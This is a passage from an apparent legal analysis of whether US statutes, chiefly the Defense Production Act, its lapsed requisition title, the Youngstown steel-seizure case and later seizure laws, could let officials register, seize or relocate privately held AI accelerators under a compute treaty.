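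The distributor's records may be even more valuable, because they can lead officials to someone with 20 accelerators in a back room. If the distributor sold 5,000 chips to 150 customers last year, its invoices contain those customers' names and addresses. Officials could then question the customers and, if any had resold their chips, question the subsequent buyers too.

### The 2023 reporting rule

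Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, directed the Commerce Department to use the DPA to make companies report on the most powerful AI models they were developing. The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and computing power.

Until Commerce wrote its own definition, a cluster counted if its machines were in one data center, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training. At the 2 × 10^15 operations per second used earlier for an H100, that is 50,000 accelerators:

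10^20 ÷ (2 × 10^15) = 50,000

The threshold was therefore about 3,000 times higher than the 16-H100 threshold in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues. The 90,000 connected accelerators in the example would exceed it, with a combined speed of 1.8 × 10^20 operations per second. If officials measured speed in the more precise 16-bit format, in which an H100 is about half as fast, the same data center would fall just below the threshold. The distributor's 20,000 crated chips would not count, because nobody had connected them.

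Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security ran a pilot survey in 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September, relying on section 705. Companies would have told the bureau each quarter about covered models and clusters, including any they planned for the next six months. The bureau could then have sent further questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. It expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. Commerce didn't publish the survey answers, and section 705 generally keeps such information confidential if the company asks.

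President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before Commerce finalized the rule. His administration has since become more interested in overseeing AI, though mostly models. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, reported that under a June 2026 order, the government asks companies for up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. Officials would learn what a new model can do, but not where its developer keeps its chips.

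The White House issued the latest order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), on September 29. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the order as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order directs agencies to use "super intelligence" and gives the President's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. A definition could affect whom a future reporting rule covers, but it does not by itself require anyone to report. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the administration announced the order together with an industry accord, and that the vice president spoke of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. No general duty to report large clusters appears to have replaced the one from 2023.

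### A survey for a relocation program

Revoking the 2023 order did not change section 705, so Commerce could start again with a lower threshold. In a new survey, it could ask for each chip's model, serial number, location, owner, operator and lender, and whether the chip is in use. The survey could include chips in storage, which the 2023 order left out. Commerce could also require owners to keep a log and report every transfer.

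That would supply most of the register that the treaty requires, including updates every 90 days. Officials could also demand 14 days' notice before an owner moves its chips. But the treaty requires approval for such a move as well, and a power to collect reports doesn't let officials block it.

Sharing the register could also raise legal problems. Companies would almost certainly ask the government to keep the locations of their chips confidential, and an official who willfully disclosed them could go to prison. The President would have to determine that withholding the register was contrary to the interest of national defense before giving it to an international body. A President who had already accepted the treaty could probably make that determination, but the companies might challenge it in court.

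Officials might also be able to keep collecting survey reports after the Act lapses, because section 705 provides that the power continues for two years after the Act ceases to be in effect. However, the sunset clause also covers section 705, and the two provisions are hard to reconcile. A cautious department would send its questions before the sunset date.

If everyone answered the government's questions under section 705, it would know where all 120,000 accelerators in the example were, who owned them and which lenders had claims on them. That would make a later removal much faster to plan. But a finance company that answered every question truthfully and let the inspectors in would have fully complied with section 705, even if it then refused to give up any chips.

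## Requisition: the power that lapsed in 1953 and the seizure laws that remain

The government would need a power of requisition to take chips from a company that refuses to sell, lease or surrender them. The DPA's requisition power lapsed in 1953, after less than three years.

The 10,000 accelerators in crates at the example data center show how requisition differs from the Act's other tools. A priority order would work only if the finance company were in the business of supplying chips, and the government would buy or lease them as a customer. Under an allocation order, Commerce could tell the company to leave the crates closed, but the company would still own the chips. Under a requisition, an official would serve a notice and the government would take the chips, whether or not the company had ever sold any. The company could dispute the price later.

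Governments normally take land through condemnation. The government files a petition in court, and the court oversees the transfer and settles the price if the two sides disagree. In a requisition, an official's order is enough to take the property, and a court becomes involved only if the owner sues. Requisition suits movable goods, which an owner could sell or hide while a case was pending.

### What section 201 allowed

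Section 201 of the *Defense Production Act of 1950* let the President requisition "equipment, supplies, or component parts thereof", as well as the materials and facilities needed to make, service or operate them. An AI accelerator is clearly equipment. The President could also requisition the use of property without taking ownership, so he could have used 30,000 accelerators for six months in their existing racks and then returned them.

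He first had to determine three things:

1. The national defense needed the use of the property.
2. The need was "immediate and impending" and allowed no delay or "resort to any other source of supply".
3. The government had exhausted all other means of obtaining the use of the property on fair and reasonable terms.

Officials who wanted the 10,000 crated chips would have had to explain why the distributor's 20,000 unsold ones would not meet the need. They would also have had to try buying or leasing the chips first. Because the first finding concerned a need to use the property, Title II would have been a poor fit for a program to lock chips away. The phrase "source of supply" suggests that Congress was thinking of goods the government wanted to use, though the government might have argued that keeping the chips from a dangerous project was itself a defense use.

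The President set the compensation, based on the property's value when the government took it. An owner who thought the amount too low received 75 percent of it promptly and had three years to sue for more. At $31,000 each, the crated chips are worth $310 million. If the President had set that figure and the finance company had rejected it, the company would have received $232.5 million promptly. If a court had then valued the chips at $340 million, the government would have owed another $107.5 million.

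Section 201 also covered property the government no longer needed. The government had to return land and buildings if the original owner wanted them back and paid their fair value, which three appraisers would set if the two sides could not agree. For movable goods, officials only had to offer the former owner a buyback where feasible. The price was the goods' current value or, if the government was selling them for less, the best offer from another buyer. If the crated chips had fallen to $4,000 each by then, the company could have recovered all 10,000 for $40 million. But officials did not have to make this offer for "fungibles", goods so alike that one is as good as another, and new accelerators of the same model come close to that description.

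In July 1951, Congress renamed the title "Authority to Requisition and Condemn", according to the U.S. Code's *Defense Production Act of 1950*. It also limited requisition mainly to movable property and required the government to go to court to take land and buildings. To condemn real property, the President only had to deem it necessary in the interest of national defense, a looser test than the three findings. But the government could take immediate possession only after depositing the estimated compensation with the court, and 75 percent of that went immediately to the owner. In the example, officials could probably have requisitioned the accelerators by order, but would have needed a court case for the building and its electrical substation.

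### Where the power came from and how it ended

Congress took most of section 201 from earlier laws. An October 1941 act had let the President requisition military and naval equipment, supplies and munitions, along with the machinery and materials for making them. It required the same three findings in nearly the same words. The government threatened to use that act against owners who refused to sell their frozen copper and steel. The 1950 version could also be used to take ordinary commercial machines, because it was not limited to military and naval equipment. Congress had already used the 75 percent payment in a 1917 law on shipbuilding.

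In March 1942, the Second War Powers Act added a faster form of condemnation. Officials could petition a court to condemn any real property they thought necessary for war purposes, "together with any personal property located thereon or used therewith", and could take possession as soon as they filed. The government could have acquired a factory and all its machines in a single court case, which is the closest any of these statutes came to a power to take a whole data center at once.

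Officials seem to have rarely used Title II. The historian Bell writes in *A Little-known Bill of Great National Significance* that Truman applied the new Act lightly until China entered the Korean War in late November 1950. Even after that, neither he nor Charles E. Wilson, who ran the mobilization, wanted the mobilization agency to dominate private business. In a 1952 U.S. Supreme Court case, Justice Felix Frankfurter surveyed presidential seizures of industrial plants and found them only in the Civil War and the two world wars, although Title II had been in force for 21 months by then. Officials had apparently not taken a factory under it, though they may have requisitioned smaller lots of goods.

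Congress had never made the requisition power permanent. The original Act authorized it in full for less than ten months, until June 30, 1951, and for one more year only as far as existing defense contracts required. Congress extended it three times, the last time to June 30, 1953. On that day, Congress let Title II expire and renewed Titles I, III and VII in a law that Neenan and Nicastro call the most consequential change to the DPA since 1950. The law also rewrote the Act's declaration of policy to match its narrower scope.

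The power most likely lapsed because the emergency was ending. Wage and price controls had stopped two months before the lapse, and the armistice in Korea came four weeks after it. If officials had hardly used requisition, it would also have been easy to give up. Letting it lapse was normal practice, too. Frankfurter had observed a year earlier that Congress either limited seizure powers to a set period or a defined emergency, or repealed them soon afterward.

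Congress let Title II lapse in 1953 rather than repealing it. A President cannot use a lapsed power or a repealed one, but Congress can revive a lapsed power more easily. The text of section 201 remained in the Act for 56 years with an expired date, and Congress could have revived it by changing the date, as it does whenever it extends the rest of the DPA. The compilers of the U.S. Code had stopped printing the text, and the 1996 edition lists it as "Omitted", but that editorial decision had no legal effect.

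Congress formally repealed the title on September 30, 2009, and the 2010 edition of the U.S. Code lists it as "Repealed". If Congress wanted a requisition power now, it would have to write a new one. The repeal is weak evidence of what lawmakers thought about taking property, because they removed the Act's three other expired titles at the same time.

### The steel mills

The courts ruled on the limits of the president's power to seize property while Title II was still in force. In April 1952, during the Korean War and a few hours before steelworkers were due to strike, President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to manage their mills for the government. They obeyed under protest and sued. A district judge ruled for the companies on April 30, and on June 2, in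 *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that the seizure was illegal.

At the time, two statutes let the President take factories, but Truman used neither. Under Title II, as amended the year before, the government would have had to condemn the mills in court and deposit money for them. Its lawyers called that procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 allowed the President to seize a plant that had failed to fill certain military orders, but officials had placed no such orders with the mills. The government admitted that it had met neither law's conditions and argued instead that the President had inherent power under the Constitution to prevent a national catastrophe.

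Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, held that the President's power had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and found it in neither. Black wrote that taking private property to keep production going was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers" and that the President could not do it as commander in chief.

The government had also argued that the companies did not need an injunction because they could sue for compensation later. Black rejected this argument because earlier cases had cast doubt on whether owners could recover from the government when officials took property unlawfully, and because the losses from seizing a working business would be hard to measure. Both points would help a cloud firm that asked a judge to block the removal of its chips before it began.

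### What Youngstown means for a President today

Judges still use the framework from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorts presidential actions into three categories. When Congress has authorized an action, expressly or by implication, the President's power is at its greatest. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the President is in a "zone of twilight", where the result may depend more on events than on legal theory. When the President acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb", and he can win only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot control.

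Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category. Congress had authorized the seizure of plants that ignored obligatory orders and condemnation under section 201, and it had dealt with strikes in the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which did not allow seizure. Truman therefore could not claim to be filling a gap in the law.

Suppose a President orders Commerce to remove the 100,000 accelerators from the example data center, citing only his constitutional powers. His lawyers might argue that the end of Title II helps him. Truman ignored a requisition procedure that Congress had given him, and today's President has no such procedure. On this view, Congress is now silent about taking equipment, which puts the President in the zone of twilight.

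The argument is probably wrong, because Congress once gave presidents this exact power, renewed it three times and then chose to let it end. Congress also kept several narrower seizure laws, each with its own conditions. Justice Tom Clark, who voted against Truman on narrower grounds than Black, relied on an 1804 case about a similar law. Congress had authorized the navy to seize certain ships sailing to French ports, and the President's instructions extended this to ships sailing from them. The Court held the resulting seizure unlawful because the President had exceeded the limits Congress set. A court could likewise rule against a President who takes equipment from a company that has not refused an order, since the surviving laws allow most seizures only after a refusal.

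Congress had rejected seizure more explicitly in *Youngstown*. In 1947 the House voted down a seizure proposal by more than three to one, and Frankfurter thought this as clear as an express ban. Congress has never held a similar vote on AI chips. A President's lawyers could argue that this distinguishes the two cases, but a court would still be more likely than not to place the action in Jackson's last category.

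Three justices left some room for presidential seizures. Frankfurter did not decide whether a President could make a short, explicitly temporary seizure that would end automatically unless Congress approved it. Justice Harold Burton said that the Court was not dealing with an imminent invasion or threatened attack. Clark thought that where Congress had laid down no procedure, the President's power depended on how grave the emergency was. If a model running in the data center were attacking the power grid, a President who shut the building for a week and immediately asked Congress for authority would have a serious argument under all three opinions. The opinions would give little support to a plan to collect every cluster in the country and hold it for decades.

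Calling the plan foreign policy would probably not make it lawful either. Jackson was willing to give the President wide latitude to use military force against the outside world, but not against domestic industry.

Justice William O. Douglas reasoned that only Congress can authorize a seizure, because the Fifth Amendment requires compensation and only Congress can raise the revenue to pay it. Even if a President could lawfully take the 100,000 chips in the data center, he would need Congress to pay for them, and they are worth about $3.1 billion.

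### The seizure laws still in force

A President who followed one of the surviving seizure statutes would be in Jackson's first category, where the President's legal position is strongest. Frankfurter's opinion includes a table of such laws, which lists the four most relevant to chips as having no time limit. Those four would therefore remain available if the DPA expired on its sunset date.

| Law | When the President can act | What he can take | What he can do with it |
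|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Service Act, section 18 | In peace or war, after a company refuses or fails to fill a qualifying military order | Any plant, mine or other facility of that company | Operate it to produce what the government requires |
| Title 10, section 4882 | In war or when war is imminent, after the owner refuses an order | A plant that makes, or could readily make, arms or necessary military supplies | Manufacture needed products there |
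| 1917 naval procurement law (50 U.S.C. 82) | In wartime, in some cases without a prior refusal | A factory or part of one | Use or operate it |
| Communications Act, section 706 | After proclaiming war or a threat of war; for radio, other national emergencies also count | Communications stations and their equipment | Close them, remove the equipment, or use and control them |

### Section 18 and military orders

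Section 18 is the most usable of the four because it does not require a war. Under the U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry*, the President can order articles or materials that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear program. He must tell the company that the order comes under this section. If the company "refuses or fails" to fill it properly, he can take immediate possession of its facilities and have a government agency run them. The owner receives fair rent. Willfully refusing an order is a felony punishable by up to three years in prison, compared with a maximum of one year under the DPA.

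Section 18 covers companies that operate a facility "capable of producing" the goods, including one already "producing or furnishing" them. The distributor's warehouse furnishes accelerators, so the Defense Department could order 5,000 of them for a military computing center and take over the warehouse if the distributor refused. None of the other surviving plant-seizure laws comes as close to letting the government seize chips. The government could probably have obtained the same chips with an ordinary rated order, but section 18 gives it a way to get them if the distributor defies the order.

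The data center is harder to seize because two companies share the work. The cloud firm operates the facility but furnishes computing time. The finance company may furnish accelerators if it leases them out, but it does not operate the facility. Officials might argue that a trained model or the results of a simulation are "articles", but in ordinary English articles and materials are things, and computing is a service. Congress added the word "services" to the DPA's allocation power when it wanted that power to cover them.

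A company that both makes chips and runs data centers is more exposed to seizure. If it refused an order for chips, the President could take "any plant, mine, or other facility of such person", which on its face includes a data center unrelated to the order. But he would have to run the data center to produce goods the government required, so this would be a poor way to shut it down. Removing its machines would be even harder to justify, since the government could not run the data center without them.

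The President must also notify the armed services committees of any order above $25 million and wait through 60 days of continuous session, not counting breaks of more than three days in either house. That wait is at least half of the draft treaty's period for consolidating chips. At $31,000 a chip, $25 million buys about 800 accelerators, so buying 100,000 without notice would take 124 separate orders, which a judge would probably see as evasion. The section also lets either house of Congress block an order by resolution. That power is probably unconstitutional, because the Supreme Court struck down a similar one-house veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), but the notice and waiting requirements may well remain in force.

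### Wartime laws for factories

The Title 10 provision dates from the National Defense Act of 1916. Congress moved it to section 2538 in 1993 and, in a law enacted in January 2021, renumbered it section 4882. *Industrial mobilization*, as the section is titled, lets the President take possession of a plant when the country is at war or war is imminent, if the owner refuses to give a military order precedence, to make what the ordering department requests, or to supply it at a price the department considers reasonable. The owner receives a fair rental.

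Refusal is a stricter trigger than section 18's "refuses or fails", a difference Clark pointed out in *Youngstown*. A cloud firm that accepted an order and then ran short of working machines would have failed to fill it, but would not have refused it. It would also be awkward to claim that war was imminent during a treaty program, since under the draft the United States and China would lead the program together.

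The plant has to be equipped to manufacture arms, ammunition or "necessary supplies for the armed forces", or be readily convertible to making them. A factory that assembles servers would easily qualify. A data center does not manufacture anything, and nobody could readily convert it into a plant that does. The government could argue that military software is a supply and that training it is manufacture, but that stretches both words. The statute also refers to arms and parts, which suggests physical goods.

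The much older naval procurement law of March 1917, codified in the U.S. Code as *Procurement of ships and material during war*, defines "factory" to include a building used for "manufacture, assembling, construction, or any process". A data center processes information, so its owner would have to argue that "any process" means any industrial process. Courts often read a general term at the end of a list in light of the items before it, and Congress in 1917 was presumably thinking of processes such as smelting or dyeing. The owner would probably win, but this wording supports the government's case better than anything in Title 10.

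The 1917 law lets the President take immediate possession of all or part of a company's factory if the company is equipped to produce ships or war material for the Navy and refuses or fails to fill an order. "War material" includes equipment for ships and airplanes and everything required in connection with producing it. If the cloud firm's customers used 20,000 accelerators to design submarine parts, the Navy could argue that the computing was required for production and take those machines, but not the other 60,000 rented ones.

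Frankfurter's table shows that the same law also lets the President take over a factory "for use or operation" in time of war, whether or not the government has an agreement with its owner. This is the broadest of the surviving plant powers because it does not require the owner to have refused anything. An owner who disputes the compensation gets half of the President's figure at once, less than Title II paid, and can sue for the rest. For 100,000 chips at the 2025 price, half would be $1.55 billion.

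Congress last declared war in 1942, and a court might not accept a smaller conflict as "time of war". Even in a declared war, the law only allows the government to use or operate what it takes. The Navy could try to argue that this covers a data center it needs to supply computing power for the fleet, but the law would not cover an agency that wanted the machines turned off, because that is neither using nor operating them.

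Two more laws in the table bear indirectly on relocating the chips, though neither would let the government take them. A 1916 statute lets the President take over transportation systems in time of war, which could provide the trucks. A 1920 law on hydroelectric power lets him take over federally licensed dams and their power lines if he believes the country's safety demands it, but the government must compensate the owner. If such a dam supplied the data center, the government could in principle control some of the center's electricity.

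### Closing a communications station

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is the only one of the four laws that mentions removing equipment. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) describes its powers as "sweeping and perhaps troubling", because a President can close stations or take control of communications networks without first asking Congress. The section originally covered radio. Congress added wire communications in January 1942, after its First World War law on telegraph and telephone systems had expired, according to a U.S. Congress report on the change.

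The U.S. Code's *Telegraphs, Telephones, and Radiotelegraphs* lets the President close "any facility or station for wire communication" and order "the removal therefrom of its apparatus and equipment" if he proclaims a state or threat of war and considers the action necessary for national security. He can also authorize the use or control of a facility. The power lasts until six months after the war or threat ends, unless Congress sets an earlier date. For radio stations, a proclaimed public peril, disaster or other national emergency is enough.

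That language comes closer than any other current law to authorizing the government to empty a data center, so a government lawyer would want to show that a data center is a wire facility. The argument has some basis. Customers send data and receive results over fiber-optic cable, and the cloud firm could not rent out its machines without those connections. The Communications Act also defines wire communication to include facilities and apparatus "incidental to such transmission".

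But the accelerators perform calculations rather than carry messages, and the cables exist to serve them, so it would be odd to call the accelerators incidental to the cables. On the government's reading, any office with a computer network would be a communications station that the President could strip of equipment in a crisis. The wire provision also lets the President suspend the communications regulator's rules for the same facilities, which suggests that Congress meant the telephone and telegraph networks the regulator oversaw. A court would probably allow the government to remove only the equipment that connects the site to public networks.

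Removing that equipment would cut off the customers who rent the 80,000 accelerators remotely, and it might interrupt a training run that drew data from elsewhere. But if the data were already in the building, an engineer on site could continue the run. The removal wouldn't affect the crated chips or the distributor's stock across town, because neither is connected to a network.

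## Whether an allocation order could redirect chips someone already owns

None of the surviving seizure laws fits a working data center well, so officials who wanted its chips would probably return to the DPA's allocation power. Suppose the Defense Department documents a need for 30,000 more accelerators. Commerce then issues an allocation order requiring the finance company and the cloud firm in the example to ship that many chips from the data center to a military computing site. Neither company sells chips, and both object.

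The link to national defense is easy to show because the military would use the chips. The government and the owner would argue over whether making the owner hand over its equipment counts as "allocating" it, a question no court has decided.

### The case for redirecting them

The government would start with the Act's definitions, under which accelerators are "materials" and a data center is a "facility".

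The owner could reply that Congress treated equipment as distinct from materials. The Act's energy provision, section 101(c), covers "materials, equipment, and services", and the old requisition title also listed equipment separately, but section 101(a)(2) does not mention it. On this view, copper waiting to go into a product is a material, but the machine that shapes it is not. The owner would probably lose this argument, because courts normally follow a statute's own definition, and the Act's definition of "materials" includes "products" regardless of how the buyer uses them.

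The government's next point is that section 101(a)(2) has no exception for goods someone has already bought and lets the President attach whatever conditions he thinks necessary. In its March 2026 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel seemed to treat moving existing goods as the easy case. It was answering the objection that "allocate" means only distributing resources, and argued that Congress's findings about production would mean little if the President "could only shuffle existing inventory".

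But "inventory" usually means stock that a company holds for sale or later use, which describes the distributor's 20,000 chips better than a rack that has been running for a year. The opinion also concerned a company that had asked for the order, so the lawyers did not have to consider an owner who wanted to keep its property. The conditions govern how the President allocates something, but they don't turn a different act, such as taking it, into allocation.

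A 1980 law about gasoline gives the government some support. In it, Congress barred the President from using the DPA to ration gasoline among end-users without congressional approval, as the U.S. Department of Justice noted in 1982. Congress would have had little reason to do so if the allocation power stopped at wholesalers. The law is therefore decent evidence that an order can reach the final user of a product, but weaker evidence that an order can take the product away. Rationing limits how much gasoline a driver may buy in the future and doesn't take fuel already in the tank.

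The government could also rely on Commerce's rules, which let the department divert materials from one use to another. Suppose Commerce orders the 30,000 chips switched from advertising to weapons design, and only a military site may handle the classified data. Moving the chips would then be the way to carry out a lawful change of use. This is probably the government's most persuasive argument, but it fails if the cloud firm could do the work without moving the chips, for example by walling off and guarding part of its own building. It also fails if the Act doesn't authorize forced transfers, because Commerce's rules can't authorize more than the Act does.

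Finally, officials have redirected finished goods before, as when FEMA stopped masks at the border in 2020. The Supreme Court remarked in *Steuart* in 1944 that the President could take material from a wasteful factory and send it to an efficient one. The Office of Legal Counsel also cites two rulings in lawsuits against the meat company Tyson Foods, one of which held that the allocation power let the President require meat plants to stay open during the pandemic.

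These examples support government control over where goods go and what a business does, but none of them involved taking equipment from an unwilling owner without buying it. FEMA used a purchase order when it wanted masks for itself, the remark in *Steuart* was not needed to decide the case, and Tyson kept its plants.

### The case against

The owner would first cite Title II, the requisition title, which had its own findings and payment rules and which Congress let expire in 1953. The government can answer that the expiration of one power does not narrow another. The allocation clause has barely changed since 1950, apart from the addition of services in 1991, so it should mean what it meant then.

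That answer helps the owner more than the government. If the clause has kept its 1950 meaning, it presumably authorizes something less than requisition, because the same Congress thought the President also needed Title II. The Second War Powers Act of 1942, from which Congress took most of the clause's wording, had a similar division. According to Neenan and Nicastro, it let the President allocate materials and facilities, and it separately clarified how much the government owed for property it requisitioned.

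In a 1982 opinion, the U.S. Department of Justice made a similar argument about price controls. It thought the words "upon such conditions" in section 101 looked broad enough to let the President set prices for allocated goods. But it warned that a court might find no such power there, because Congress had put price controls in Title IV and let that title expire in 1953. Congress also put the requisition power in a separate title and let that title expire.

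The comparison is good but imperfect. The opinion called the question unclear and relied partly on a 1953 committee report that described price controls as no longer necessary. It also suggested some limited price rules might survive, such as a ban on charging different customers different prices. By the same reasoning, an allocation order might validly include a small, temporary transfer, such as lending 50 servers to a nearby defense project. A permanent transfer of 30,000 chips would be much closer to requisition.

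Another difficulty is that Section 101 has no procedure for compensating an owner. Government lawyers could argue that it needs none, because the Constitution requires just compensation for property the government takes and the owner can sue for it. A lawsuit might eventually get the finance company paid, but it wouldn't show that Congress had authorized the taking.

When Congress authorized officials to take goods, in 1941 and 1950, it included rules on payment. Under Title II, the finance company would have received most of the government's price promptly, even if it rejected the amount, whereas under section 101 it would receive nothing for $930 million worth of chips until it won in court. Congress probably left payment rules out of section 101 because it expected owners either to keep their goods or to sell them to a customer.

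The owner's best argument is that the government's reading would have made Title II almost pointless. An official in 1951 would have had little reason to make Title II's three findings if he could have had the same goods shipped to him under Title I by finding it "necessary or appropriate". Statutes do often contain overlapping powers, and the government could also say that Title II was for acquiring property, whereas allocation moves it to whoever needs it. But that distinction is weak, because Title II also let the President take only the use of property.

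Another part of the Act suggests that Congress thought of allocation as dividing up a supply. As the Act stood in 1982, a President who allocated a material in the civilian market had to leave each business a fair share, based as far as practicable on what it had received in an earlier period. A firm that bought 10 percent of the country's accelerators last year could expect about 10 percent of whatever civilians got this year. The idea of a fair share is hard to apply to chips a company already owns. The rule did not cover allocations directly to defense agencies, so it is only a clue to what "allocation" means.

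Together, these arguments favor the owner. "Allocate" can reasonably cover telling a company what it may do with its chips or who may buy them, but it is a poor fit for an order to surrender them.

### What the tariff ruling adds

A recent decision about a different emergency law strengthens the owner's position. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the President respond to foreign threats by, among other things, regulating imports. President Trump used it in 2025 to put tariffs on goods from nearly every country. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the law did not authorize the tariffs.

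All six justices in the majority agreed on an ordinary reading of the text. IEEPA gives the President nine powers over foreign-linked property, including the powers to block, compel and prohibit transactions, and none of them mentions tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that when Congress deals with both regulating and taxing, it does so "separately and expressly". Congress likewise dealt with allocation and requisition in different titles of the Defense Production Act. In this respect a chip owner has a better case than the importers had, because Congress let the requisition title lapse, while IEEPA never had a tariff title.

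IEEPA also shows how Congress writes when it wants to give broad control over property itself. It lets the President "direct and compel" the use, transfer and transportation of property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest, whereas Section 101(a)(2) uses only the verb "allocate".

The government could try to distinguish the tariff case in two ways. First, the majority relied heavily on the fact that the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress alone, whereas Congress has repeatedly lent presidents the power to take property for defense. Second, Section 101(a)(2) has broad language like that of another trade law, under which the Court upheld import fees in 1976. According to the official summary of the ruling, the Court distinguished that law partly because it has "sweeping, discretion-conferring language" that IEEPA lacks. But the other reason was that the trade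 law mentions import duties in a neighboring provision, and no current section of Title I mentions requisition.

The Supreme Court also found it telling that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in almost half a century. No known allocation order in the DPA's 76 years has taken installed equipment from an unwilling owner. That absence is weaker evidence than it was for IEEPA. Presidents use IEEPA constantly, but James Baker, the former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, found that the government had barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

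### Major questions and Loper Bright

In striking down the tariffs, Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires the government to have clear authorization from Congress for an extraordinary claim of power. Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought the doctrine unnecessary, and the three dissenters would not have applied it to a foreign affairs statute like this one. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) argues that the decision makes the doctrine look more tenuous. A post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that the case confirms that the doctrine applies only when the government claims a power that is both new and transformative.

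Removing chips from a private data center under section 101 would certainly be new, but whether it would be transformative depends on how many chips the government wanted. In *Is Mobilization a Major Question?*, Ward (2025), who runs an industrial policy office at the Pentagon, considers how the major questions doctrine could affect large DPA orders. Ward points out that the Supreme Court has applied the doctrine to a program worth about $50 billion and called the effects of another, about ten times larger, "staggering". At $31,000 each, $50 billion would buy 1.6 million accelerators. The order for 30,000 is worth less than a fiftieth of that amount, but a program to collect every large cluster in the country could easily exceed $50 billion. Ward warns against treating these figures as a fixed threshold.

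Roberts and the two justices who joined him refused to exempt emergency statutes from the doctrine, but they accepted that Congress may want to give the President flexibility in many national security matters. The DPA is also openly a law for directing private industry, so some compulsion under it is unsurprising. The doctrine would therefore probably matter most for a very large program. The six justices' reasoning about separate powers is more useful to the owner of a single data center because it doesn't require the case to be a major one.

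*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) affects orders of any size. For forty years, judges had usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright*, so judges must now decide the best reading themselves. Patrick Jacobi, a former Justice Department lawyer, told Goldberg that the government is entitled to "no deference" for its new interpretation of the DPA in the Sable pipeline case. The same would apply to a new interpretation of "allocate" for chips.

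The decision leaves in place the discretion that Congress clearly gave. The President could still decide that the military needs 30,000 chips rather than 20,000, and a judge would be reluctant to second-guess him. But the judge would decide whether shipping them from an unwilling owner counts as allocation. Ward notes that Commerce's existing rules are now open to challenge too. That could hurt either side, because a judge who doesn't defer to Commerce's view that it may divert materials need not defer to the exception for equipment that a company keeps for its own use.

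Judges may also still defer somewhat to the executive branch on security matters, even when interpreting a statute. At least one judge has found unstated powers in the DPA since the tariff ruling. Judge Wilson found in August 2026 that the Act implicitly overrides state law, but his decision is on appeal and did not involve an owner who wanted to keep its equipment.

### Which orders could reach which chips

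The answer depends on the order and on where the chips are. The table covers cases in which the military has a documented need for computing, the DPA is in force and the owner objects. In the example of chips in transit, 2,000 accelerators are on a truck to a laboratory that has already paid for them and owns them.

"Well supported" means both the text and past practice favor the government, although some of that practice comes from wartime statutes. "Contestable" means a judge could reasonably rule either way. "Unsupported" means the government would need something like the old requisition power, or a power Congress never gave.

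| Hardware | Forbid a sale | Stop use | Reserve capacity for the government | Compel a sale | Compel shipment to a named site | Compel destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse stock (20,000) | Well supported | Well supported | Well supported | Well supported, with a rated order | Well supported after a purchase; otherwise contestable | Unsupported |
| Chips in transit (2,000) | Well supported | Well supported | Contestable | Contestable | Contestable | Unsupported |
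| Crates on site (10,000) | Well supported | Well supported | Contestable | Contestable | Contestable | Unsupported |
| Idle racks (10,000) | Well supported | Well supported | Well supported, as computing time | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Racks in use (80,000) | Well supported | Contestable | Well supported, as computing time | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |

An order forbidding a sale is the easiest to defend because the owner keeps its chips and can go on using them. In 1942 officials stopped dealers from selling new cars, and they later restricted sales of machinery from closed gold mines. Forbidding the data center to sell its chips would keep them from being scattered among many buyers while the government decided what it needed.

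An order to keep the crates closed or the idle racks switched off would resemble the copper bans of 1951, which covered metal that manufacturers already had on their shelves. An order restricting racks already in use would be harder to defend. The government could probably forbid a particular kind of job, since the 1950 House report expected bans on particular uses, but the closest precedent for shutting down everything is the gold mine order, which officials issued under a broader wartime law. Turning off all 80,000 chips would also be hard to justify if the military needed only 30,000.

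**Reserving capacity.** The distributor sells chips and the cloud firm sells computing time, so each can hold some back for the government. If the cloud firm's racks are busy, the government would also need a rated order to displace existing customers. The laboratory waiting for the truck sells neither chips nor computing time, so if Commerce told it to hold its 2,000 chips for future military orders, it could argue that it has no business from which to fill them. An order to reserve the crated chips could be contested for a similar reason, unless the finance company regularly leases chips to others.

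**Compelling a sale.** An allocation order can keep the distributor's stock available, but the purchase would be made through a rated order. It is less clear whether the government could force a sale of the chips on the truck. FEMA's mask rule let officials buy goods out of a shipment, and at first it covered shipments that were not sales. But the rule applied only at the border, and the laboratory could argue that it had bought the chips for its own use. The finance company might have to lease out its crated chips if leasing is part of its business, which would demand less of it than a sale. Forcing a sale of chips in racks would amount to requisitioning them, even if the government used a purchase order.

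If the Defense Department buys the distributor's chips, the distributor must deliver them under the contract. Without a purchase, Commerce could order the distributor to send them to a particular warehouse while still owning them, but the distributor could reasonably question whether such an order allocates anything to anyone. The remark in *Steuart* gives the government a real argument for moving the crates, because they are an unused supply of material. It gives much less support for moving the racks, because they are equipment a business is already using.

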